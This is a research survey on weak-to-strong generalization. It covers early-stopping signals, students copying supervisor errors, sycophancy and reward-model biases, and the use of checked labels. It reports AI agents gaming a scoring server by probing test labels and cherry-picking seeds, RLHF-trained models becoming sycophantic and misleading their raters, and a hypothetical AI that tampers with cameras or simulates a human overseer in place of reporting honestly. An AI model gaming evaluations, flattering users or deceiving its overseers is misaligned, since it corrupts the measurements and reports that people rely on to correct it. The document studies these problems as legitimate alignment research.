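In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days.

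The agents had no direct access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. They therefore used ground truth indirectly to select their methods. Some changed their answer to one test example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best.

Tests on other data are a better guide to what the agents had found. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. Wen and colleagues let the settings change for these tests, but not the method. They also applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

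### Which stopping signals researchers have tried

Agreement with the supervisor on held-out examples appears to be the only label-free signal developed for image classifiers that has been used to choose a checkpoint in this setting. No published experiment seems to have used prediction changes, susceptibility, disagreement between students or the dimension of the representations this way. The later studies described here also do not measure the gain from oracle stopping, so Burns and colleagues' 2023 figures remain the main evidence of how much well-timed stopping helps.

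Some of the signals would need changes first. Label Wave counts how many answers change from one epoch to the next, but a run of two epochs gives only one count, and accuracy may already be falling before the first epoch ends. A developer could instead check every few hundred steps how many of the student's answers on a fixed set of unlabelled inputs have changed. This would take little compute, but it is unknown whether the count would be lowest near the best checkpoint.

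Wen and colleagues' agents did use several label-free signals for other purposes. One method, which reached a PGR of 62%, measured how far the loss on each example fell during training and softened the labels of the examples whose loss fell least. Another, which reached a PGR of 93%, tested whether the student preferred the same response when the two responses appeared in the opposite order. It made many small random changes to the student's parameters, then moved the parameters in the directions that made the student's answers more confident and more consistent.

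That consistency score comes closest to a stopping signal because it ranks versions of a student on unlabelled examples. But a student that confidently chose the longer response every time would get a perfect score.

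## Supervisor errors that the student can predict

A supervisor that always prefers the longer response makes predictable errors, which a student can repeat on new inputs. In an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues tested how much predictability matters by holding the supervisor's error rate fixed and changing only which labels were wrong.

### The same error rate with different errors

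The first experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions. A medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family turned each question into a list of numbers, and both the supervisor and the student were linear probes that read those lists. The student could use every number, but the supervisor could use only the first *k*. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers a weight of zero. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on 10,000 questions, had it label 13,000 more, and trained the student on those labels.

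The student hardly improved on its supervisor. On test questions, it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

Next, they randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match each supervisor's accuracy. The student was now substantially more accurate than its labels, even though as many labels were wrong as before.

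A third version combined the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features and flipped some of them at random. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of questions and a random 20% of its labels are flipped. The labels are then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A student that removes the random errors is right 80% of the time, 12 points more than its labels, but still repeats all of the supervisor's own mistakes.

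Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that recent theoretical work also finds students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

### How soon the student copies them

The probes show the result of training but not how the student reaches it. To study that process, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same error rate for each of several language datasets. One set contained a weak model's real errors. They made each of the others by flipping the correct labels of random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or the examples it answered correctly with the most confidence.

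PGR varied widely across the six patterns. The last two differ in how strongly the wrong labels contradict what a capable student could work out for itself. A wrong label contradicts little if a strong model is unsure of the answer. The most adversarial pattern puts wrong labels on examples that a strong model confidently gets right, because these are the clearest examples of the task.

The pattern of errors also affected how training progressed. When the errors came from a weak model, students often generalized well for a while and then began to learn the errors. This happened much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, students often kept improving at the task throughout training without learning the errors.

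To copy the supervisor's errors on long prompts in a yes-or-no task, the student has to work out the right answer and then give the opposite one. The students still learned this quickly, presumably because length is easy to detect and the reversal applies to every long prompt.

The formula for learning speeds shows how this affects early stopping. In the earlier worked case, the truth had size 1 and speed 1, and the mistake had size 0.5, so the supervisor's squared error was 0.25. The table varies only the mistake's speed.

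| Speed of the mistake | Student's lowest error | Time of lowest error | Times with less than half the supervisor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 4.6 | 1 to 123 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 2.7 | 1 to 12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.6 | None |
| 10 | 0.25 | End of training | None |

If the student learns the mistake as fast as the truth, even oracle stopping removes only a fifth of the supervisor's error. If it learns the mistake at least twice as fast, stopping early gains nothing in this example. Early stopping therefore helps most with errors of intermediate difficulty, such as those a weak model makes. Random errors may never do enough harm to make it necessary, and the student learns very easy errors too quickly for there to be a good checkpoint.

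### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tried to make imitation as easy as possible. They added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every prompt, depending on the weak model's label, and then asked the student what it thought. The student could match its supervisor perfectly by repeating the opinion in the prompt.

Average PGR fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, with an uncertainty of nearly 11 points either way. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but its average PGR is not clearly above zero.

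This experiment is artificial, but a chatbot user might write a sentence just like the added one. A student that learns to repeat it has learned *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a remedy for errors tied to an irrelevant feature. After the usual fine-tuning, the developer trains the student again on only the examples about which it is most confident. This should help if the student is less confident where it has copied a mistake. But if the student simply repeats the opinion in the prompt, there is no reason to expect it to be less confident on the mistakes it copies.

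### Length, flattery and confidence in real supervisors

Real supervisors have some habits that resemble the longest-prompt pattern. The best measurements of these habits come from preference judgments, in which a person or a language model (an *AI judge*) chooses the better of two responses.

Length is the best-documented influence. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner, and winning summaries were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones. Some of those wins may be deserved, since a longer summary can contain more. People show the same tendency. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in AI judges. AI judges differ in how strongly they favour length.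 *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than humans did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2 points less.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from quality in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting responses so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. They compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority verdict of three people. AI judges chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. When the rewrite added jargon or made the response vaguer, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

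Flattery can still sway human raters, even though people in that study split evenly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read an AI's reply to a made-up personal dispute and judged it from the user's point of view. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than the alternative and trusted the sycophantic AI more.

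The difference may depend on whether the raters wrote the prompts themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged replies to someone else's question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that raters reward agreement most when they wrote the prompt, because an agreeable reply then matches their own belief. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but the possibility matters for developers who collect ratings from users during ordinary conversations.

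Confident wording also sways people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators trusted assertive responses more and noticed fewer of their factual errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong answers. Adding expressions of doubt to exactly those answers lowered acceptance to 34%. Only 36 wrong answers received the added doubt, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

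An AI judge may also favour its own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a strong bias of this kind in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B.

Whether a student can learn such a bias depends partly on its inputs. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges tended to favour whichever response came first, and their verdicts on overall quality were consistent in only about 70% of cases when the two responses were swapped. A student that receives the responses in the same order as the judge can learn to favour the first one. A reward model that scores each response separately does not receive the order, so if the developer randomizes it, the judge's bias only adds random error to that model's training labels. Randomization does not protect against a preference for length, flattery or confidence, because these are properties of the response itself.

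Real supervisors are therefore closest to the mixture in the probe experiment. More data can average out raters' disagreements and careless mistakes, but not the preferences that a student can infer from the text.

### From a slight preference to a rule

Reward models show many of the same preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, but only on questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion. The table shows how often each model then sided with the user.

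| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% |

Each model had picked the right answer when the user made no suggestion, so ignorance cannot explain these errors. But the test does not show where the habit came from.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in the training data. In pairs where only one response contained jargon, human raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on such data showed a much stronger preference for jargon than people did on the rewritten pairs. In pairs where only one response used a structured format, such as a list, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The reward models preferred structure very strongly, but so did people when only the structure changed. A strong preference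 in the student is therefore not always an exaggeration of the supervisor's.

Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how a small bias can grow. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and 60% of the time raters choose a response that endorses the belief over one that corrects it. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the endorsing response ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Training a chatbot against that reward multiplies its odds of endorsing the belief by exp(0.41 × β), where β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot endorses the belief 30% of the time before this training, the share rises to 39% at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

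This calculation assumes that all endorsing responses have one score and all correcting responses another. If the raters had chosen at random, the two scores would be equal and the share would stay at 30% no matter how strong the training was. But a ten-point lean in the raters' choices can lead the chatbot to show the same preference in almost all its responses.

Shapira and colleagues took many prompts in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others,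 so an average over all prompts could hide the damage.

The chatbot's gains can also come from persuasion rather than accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports that people's false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems after RLHF, although the model had not become better at either task.

### When removing one bias adds another

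Developers who try to remove a known bias can introduce a predictable error in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models whose training data was designed to discourage a preference for length. Some of these models penalized length instead, and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Length and confident wording both correlate with a high reward, and when one no longer raises the reward, training can shift to the other.

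Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of existing responses cannot always show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, even if those scores use the true reward. So the developer also has to examine the newly trained model's outputs.

### Learning to predict the supervisor

Removing known biases one at a time would not be enough if the student could predict the supervisor's judgment as a whole. Christiano and colleagues raise this concern with a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show nothing wrong, whatever is really happening. The developer wants to train the AI to report what it knows about the real situation, but the training answers come from people who can see only the screen.

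A *human simulator* answers as a person watching the screen would. Whenever the cameras have fooled people, this strategy fits their answers better than an honest report does. To learn it, a student has to predict human judgment well. A weak student may not be able to, and may have to memorize the mistakes one by one. A capable student may already have learned from human writing what people notice, believe and overlook, and then only needs to apply that knowledge.

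Honest reporting may also be the harder strategy. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, discusses cases in *ELK prize results* where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating what the AI knows. It also considers rewarding answers that are more variable or more sensitive to the AI's internal state, which requires no labels. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary as required without becoming more truthful.

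In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which seems to suggest the opposite. But those supervisors were small language models, whose particular errors a large student is unlikely to have learned, so greater capability may mainly have helped it learn the truth. With a human supervisor, a more capable student could learn both the truth and the mistakes faster. The probe experiment supports this reading, because the student in it had all of its supervisor's features and readily copied the mistakes.

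Evidence on how model size affects the copying of human errors is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy increased with model size. But in Fein and colleagues' results, the Skywork-Qwen reward model with 8 billion parameters favored the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, while the one with 0.6 billion did so 43% of the time. Both came from the same training pipeline, but the comparison is imperfect because each model was tested only on questions it could answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored the wrong answer 58% of the time, which suggests that training data can matter at least as much as size.

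A more direct test would use people as the weak supervisors, and Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

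## Why unlabelled signals cannot settle the question alone, and what checked labels add

A model trained by gradient descent learns the truth and a supervisor's predictable errors in the same way, so a developer could record every checkpoint, output and label from a training run and still not know which patterns were mistakes.

### Two worlds with the same training run

In the two-component example from the section on gradient descent, the supervisor's scores contain component 1, with size 1 and speed 1, and component 2, with size 0.5 and speed 0.01. In world A, as in that section, component 2 is the supervisor's mistake. In world B, the supervisor makes no mistakes, and component 2 is a true pattern that the student learns slowly.

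The inputs and the supervisor's labels are the same in both worlds. Gradient descent uses only these, so the student has the same parameters at every step. Every possible label-free signal therefore has the same value in both worlds, even though the student's squared error against the truth differs.

| Stopping time | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 69 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
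| End of training | 0.25 | 0 |

A label-free rule that stops at *t* = 5 in world A must also stop there in world B. The best compromise is to stop at about *t* = 69, when the student has learned half of component 2, but in world A the error is then about a hundred times the lowest possible. No label-free rule can guarantee an error below 0.0625 in both worlds. Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't help, because the average of the two worlds' errors is at least 0.0625 at every moment.

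Several theorems support the same point in more general settings. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that when the risk of a label being wrong varies with the input, learning reliably from flawed labels requires clean examples or strong assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that every method of estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from a new source depends on an assumption about how that source differs from the old one.

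Simpler errors can cause the same problem. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) considers errors that depend only on the true class. Suppose a supervisor marks 40% of a certain kind of email as spam. If it makes no mistakes, most of these emails are genuine. If it misses half of all spam and never flags a genuine email, 80% of them are spam, so the best answer changes from "genuine" to "spam".

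More data would not help. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a stronger student model that combines its own biased knowledge with a weaker model's biased labels. In their framework, training on the weak labels does not converge to the truth however many examples there are, even if the student rewrites the labels first. They construct another procedure that does converge, but they describe it as idealized, and it requires knowing the mathematical form of the models' outputs.

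### The assumption behind each signal

A stopping rule can still work if its assumption about the supervisor's errors is true. For example, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under mild conditions on the noise, a method that finds the best classifier for the flawed labels when given enough data also finds the best one for the correct labels. Each signal in the earlier sections depends on its own assumption.

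| Signal | Assumption about the supervisor's errors |
|---|---|
| Loss on individual examples | The student fits wrong labels later than correct ones |
| Size of the gradient | The errors average out over a larger sample |
| Prediction changes | Fitting the errors unsettles the answers to similar inputs |
| Random-label tests | The errors have as little pattern as random labels |
| Held-out agreement | Copying errors in training does not help to predict errors on new inputs |
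| Agreement between students | Different students learn different errors |
| Representation change | Mislabelled examples move separately, not as a group |

Random errors usually satisfy all seven assumptions. A mistaken rule that every student learns easily can violate all of them.

### When the mistake is as easy to learn as the truth

In world A, the training loss slows down once the student has learned component 1. If both components have speed 1, the squared distance from the supervisor is 1.25 × exp(−2*t*), which declines smoothly with no such change. The student's scores are always the supervisor's scores multiplied by 1 − exp(−*t*), so if a positive score means spam, every checkpoint after the start gives the same answers as the supervisor. The small gain from perfect timing in the previous section therefore comes from shrinking all the scores, not from avoiding the mistake.

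If the mistake has speed 10, the loss has a misleading bend. It falls quickly until about *t* = 0.2 and more slowly after that. A developer who took the slowdown for the start of memorization and stopped training there would have a student that had learned 86% of the mistake and only 18% of the truth. Its squared error would be 0.86, against 0.25 at the end of training.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained models on labels from automatic sources, often simple rules that search for certain words. Early in training, RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 billion words, matched the correct labels better than the rules' labels, but it later moved towards the rules. Versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words tended to fit the rules' labels first and struggled to outperform the rules at any checkpoint.

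### What each signal would register

Suppose a developer tracks a student on 10,000 new emails, including 400 genuine invoices that the supervisor would always mark as spam. The student has learned everything else and now learns to mark invoices as spam.

The count of *prediction changes* would rise by 400 in total and then settle, so Label Wave might stop just before the rise. But if those emails really were scams, the same 400 changes would be an improvement. If the student learned the rule in the first epoch with the rest of the task, there would be no separate rise. This is inference, because Yuan and colleagues had good results with human labels and other input-dependent errors but did not isolate a mistaken rule that covers a whole group of inputs.

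*Random-label tests* would probably detect nothing, because the student has not memorized anything. This is also an inference, since no published experiment seems to have tested susceptibility on a supervisor with a known rule of this kind.

*Held-out agreement* would rise from 96% to 100%, so selecting by it would favour the worse checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of selection directly on eight text datasets, using held-out labels from the same automatic sources as the training labels to choose the stopping time and other training settings. The students barely outperformed the sources' own labels and did no better than students with randomly chosen settings. When they used correct held-out labels instead, every method they tested clearly outperformed the sources.

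*Agreement between students* would stay high, because both would learn the rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found this failure in their reward models, which all overrated lists.

*Representation change* is harder to predict. If the 400 invoices moved together, like the mislabelled birds in the earlier example, the local dimension might not rise. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though Baygorrea and Gomes's related measure peaked far too early when the errors depended on the class.

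Once the student knew the rule, the *loss on individual examples* would be low for the invoices, so a mixture model would class their labels as correct. Song and colleagues' survey reports that methods for selecting apparently clean examples can do considerably worse on input-dependent errors than on symmetric noise, because they confuse correct labels with wrong ones. It also cites a statistical test which found that the errors in Clothing1M, the set of shopping photographs, depend on the photograph.

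As with double descent, a signal can correctly detect memorization and still lead to a bad decision. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they memorized the cars, but larger, deeper networks reached their best observed accuracy on new cats and dogs after fitting every random label, and stopping earlier brought no visible benefit. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

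Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analyse a simpler model with a fixed kernel. Part of the kernel learns the shared rule, and the rest lets the model memorize exceptions. Depending on the balance between the two parts, test error either reaches its minimum partway through training or keeps falling until the student has fitted every label.

### Contradictions

Logical constraints can sometimes prove an error without labels. If a student says that an email is spam and also that it is genuine, one of the answers must be wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines such constraints with the assumption that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. Its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four real datasets.

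These constraints are supplied knowledge about the truth, so they can distinguish between possibilities that the labels alone cannot. But they only detect errors that produce a contradiction. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that errors shared by several models produce no contradiction when they are consistent with one another. For example, a student that marks every invoice as spam makes errors that are consistent with one another.

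Disagreement also limits how accurate two classifiers can both be. If two AI judges give different answers to 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they make at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one is no more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build alarms. It works out every combination of accuracies that is logically possible given the judges' answers, without assuming that their errors are independent. Similarly, two checkpoints that disagree on 10% of inputs cannot both be more than 95% accurate, but the disagreement does not show which is better.

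### Where to spend checked labels

In the two-world example, one exact check would tell the worlds apart, because the supervisor is right about every input in world B and wrong about nearly every input in world A. Real supervisors are right about most inputs in either case, so a developer needs more checks, and it matters which inputs they cover.

If two checkpoints give the same answer to an input, checking that answer cannot show which checkpoint is more accurate. The developer should therefore check a random sample of the inputs where they disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, the checkpoints disagree on 10% of inputs, and the earlier one is right on 60% of those. The earlier checkpoint is then 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 percentage points more accurate overall.

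The number of checks comes from the standard formula for testing whether a coin is fair. If *p* is the share of disagreements on which the better checkpoint is right, the developer needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference when there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real one at 80%. If the developer checked random inputs instead, only one in ten would be a disagreement, so they would need ten times as many checks.

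| Better checkpoint right on | Difference in accuracy | Checked disagreements | Checked random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of disagreements | 1 point | 783 | 7,830 |
| 60% | 2 points | 194 | 1,940 |
| 70% | 4 points | 47 | 470 |

In the opening example of 1,000 emails, the early checkpoint was right on 80 of the 95 emails whose answers changed. If those were the only disagreements, checking about 15 of them would probably have been enough to reject the later checkpoint.

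Checking disagreements compares two checkpoints without measuring how good either is, so it cannot reveal a mistake that both have learned. To find such mistakes, the developer also has to check some inputs on which the checkpoints agree.

With many checkpoints, the developer can choose the checks one at a time. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) studies this procedure for a set of finished models. After each correct label, the method estimates which model is best and selects the next input for an expert to label. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes a method by Sawade and colleagues (2012) that chooses inputs to maximize the statistical power of a comparison between two models. The 2024 paper extends this method to every pair in a larger set. The checkpoints of a training run are also a set of models, so these methods should apply to them.

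A developer who has correct labels can also train on them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of using correct labels to choose a model mostly levelled off at about 30 per class. But for most of the classification tasks, training directly on as few as 10 per class gave better results than using them to guide training on the flawed labels. Even with 5 per class, training on the flawed labels first and then on the correct ones helped. This second stage worked best when about half of the correct labels contradicted the supervisor, and was much less effective when more than 70% matched. A random sample would usually exceed that level if the supervisor were 80% accurate, since about 80% of the labels would match.

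Those tasks may have been unusually easy to learn from a few examples. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with more classes and more specialized subjects, and wrote the labelling rules more carefully. In many settings, a student trained on correct labels needed over 1,000 of them to match one trained on the rules' labels.

### Anchor labels for choosing supervisors

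Li and Cai (November 2026) calculate how many clean labels, which they call *anchors*, a developer needs to choose between several weak supervisors. They assume a linear student, so training it on an average of two supervisors' labels gives the same average of the students trained on each supervisor's labels separately. This assumption covers a last layer trained on fixed features, and it allows early stopping if the developer sets the stopping time in advance.

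They construct their own pair of worlds, with two supervisors and the same unlabelled evidence in both. In the first world, a student trained on supervisor 1's labels has a larger squared error than the supervisor, 4.25 against 3.25. In the second, the student's error is smaller, 8.25 against 11.25. For supervisor 2, the results in the two worlds are swapped. Any method that decides without anchors whether to train the student is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

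The missing information turns out to be small. If two students have outputs *s* and *s*′ and the truth is *f*, the first student's squared error minus the second's is

mean(*s*²) − mean(*s*′²) − 2 × mean(*f* × (*s* − *s*′))

The developer can compute the first two terms from unlabelled inputs. Only the last term depends on the truth, and it is a single number that the developer can estimate by averaging over anchors. The same algebra applies to two checkpoints of one student. If *s* is the final checkpoint in the two-component example and *s*′ is the checkpoint at *t* = 5, the missing mean is 0.007 in world A and 0.24 in world B.

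The number of anchors needed depends on the decision. Each time the difference between a student and the labels it trains on halves, a developer needs four times as many anchors to tell whether the student will outperform those labels. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of any mistake, 100 to 110 anchors were enough to answer between 2 and 256 such questions when they were all the same. When the questions were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

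To weight k supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most k − 1 numbers, however large the student is. With five supervisors and a label noise variance of 1, the simulations imply that 400 anchors would leave an average excess error of about 0.01.

All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and fine-tuning a whole language model does not satisfy their assumption of a linear student. They also choose anchors at random, which can miss rare groups of inputs. If 1% of emails are genuine invoices, a random set of 100 anchors will miss them all 37% of the time.

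### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' *trust functions*, from June 2026, use ground truth from other tasks. A small network scores the supervisor's labels, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores. This method addresses the supervisor's errors before training rather than detecting when the student starts to copy them.

The table shows how many correct labels this took. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

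| Correct labels used to train the trust function | Answers it scored | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chess puzzles | Chess puzzles | 76% |
| 1,000 chess puzzles | Chess puzzles | 84% |
| 50,000 chess puzzles | Chess puzzles | 96% |
| About 100,000 multiple-choice questions | Five other multiple-choice datasets | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | Multiple-choice questions | 56% |

The method suits a developer who can check easy problems but not hard ones, though it can keep many incorrect labels. When the trust function was trained on one set of mathematical problems and then scored answers to a harder set, only 69% of the labels it kept were correct, compared with 98% on the multiple-choice datasets.

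The multiple-choice experiments also used ground truth from the new datasets to decide how many labels to keep. To compare filters fairly, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. In practice, they suggest choosing the cut-off with a small set of checked labels from the new task. If a developer checks *n* labels above a fixed cut-off, then with 95% confidence the true share of wrong labels is at most the observed share plus √(3.0/(2*n*)). With 200 checks, this margin is 8.7 percentage points, so even if only 1% of the checked labels were wrong, the upper bound would be just under 10%.

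### When nobody can check

Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that a trust function cannot help where there is no ground truth at all. A developer without any might look for a second supervisor. If the second supervisor's scores in the two-world example do not contain component 2, either the first supervisor invented it or the second one missed it. If both supervisors' scores contain it, either it is true or they make the same mistake. A second supervisor therefore helps only if the developer knows how its errors relate to the first one's.

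If the errors are independent, three supervisors are enough to reveal how accurate each one is. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, develop methods based on this assumption. In the simplest case, there are two possible answers and each supervisor is equally accurate on both. If supervisors 1 and 2 have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and agree on a share *a* of inputs, then

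2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1) × (2*p*₂ − 1)

Three supervisors form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. For instance, if every pair agrees 68% of the time, each supervisor is 80% accurate, assuming they all do better than chance.

Shared errors make this calculation too optimistic. Suppose three supervisors all mislabel the same 10% of emails, and each also independently mislabels 10% of the rest. Each is then 81% accurate. Every pair agrees on 83.8% of emails, and from that agreement rate the equations give an accuracy of 91%, which leaves out nearly all of the shared error.

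*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

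Supervisors of different kinds may be more independent of each other. *SALUS* (2026) combines several types of automatic check to find wrong answers in benchmarks that ask a model to turn questions into database queries. Checks of different types had an average correlation of only 0.081. But different kinds of supervisor can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of the other kind.

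Repeated labels from one supervisor can also help, but only if its errors vary, because a supervisor that gives the same answer every time provides only one label. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) proves that a task with *C* classes requires at least 2*C* − 1 labels per example, which is 3 for two classes and 19 for ten.

Choosing how to combine supervisors can require ground truth. Hossain and colleagues found that the better voting method depends on whether a mistake is shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group, and they recommend using trusted examples to choose the method. Similarly, Li and Cai prove that, with three or more supervisors whose individual errors are unrelated to what a student would learn from the others, unlabelled data provide everything needed to weight the supervisors except one number, which has to come from anchors.
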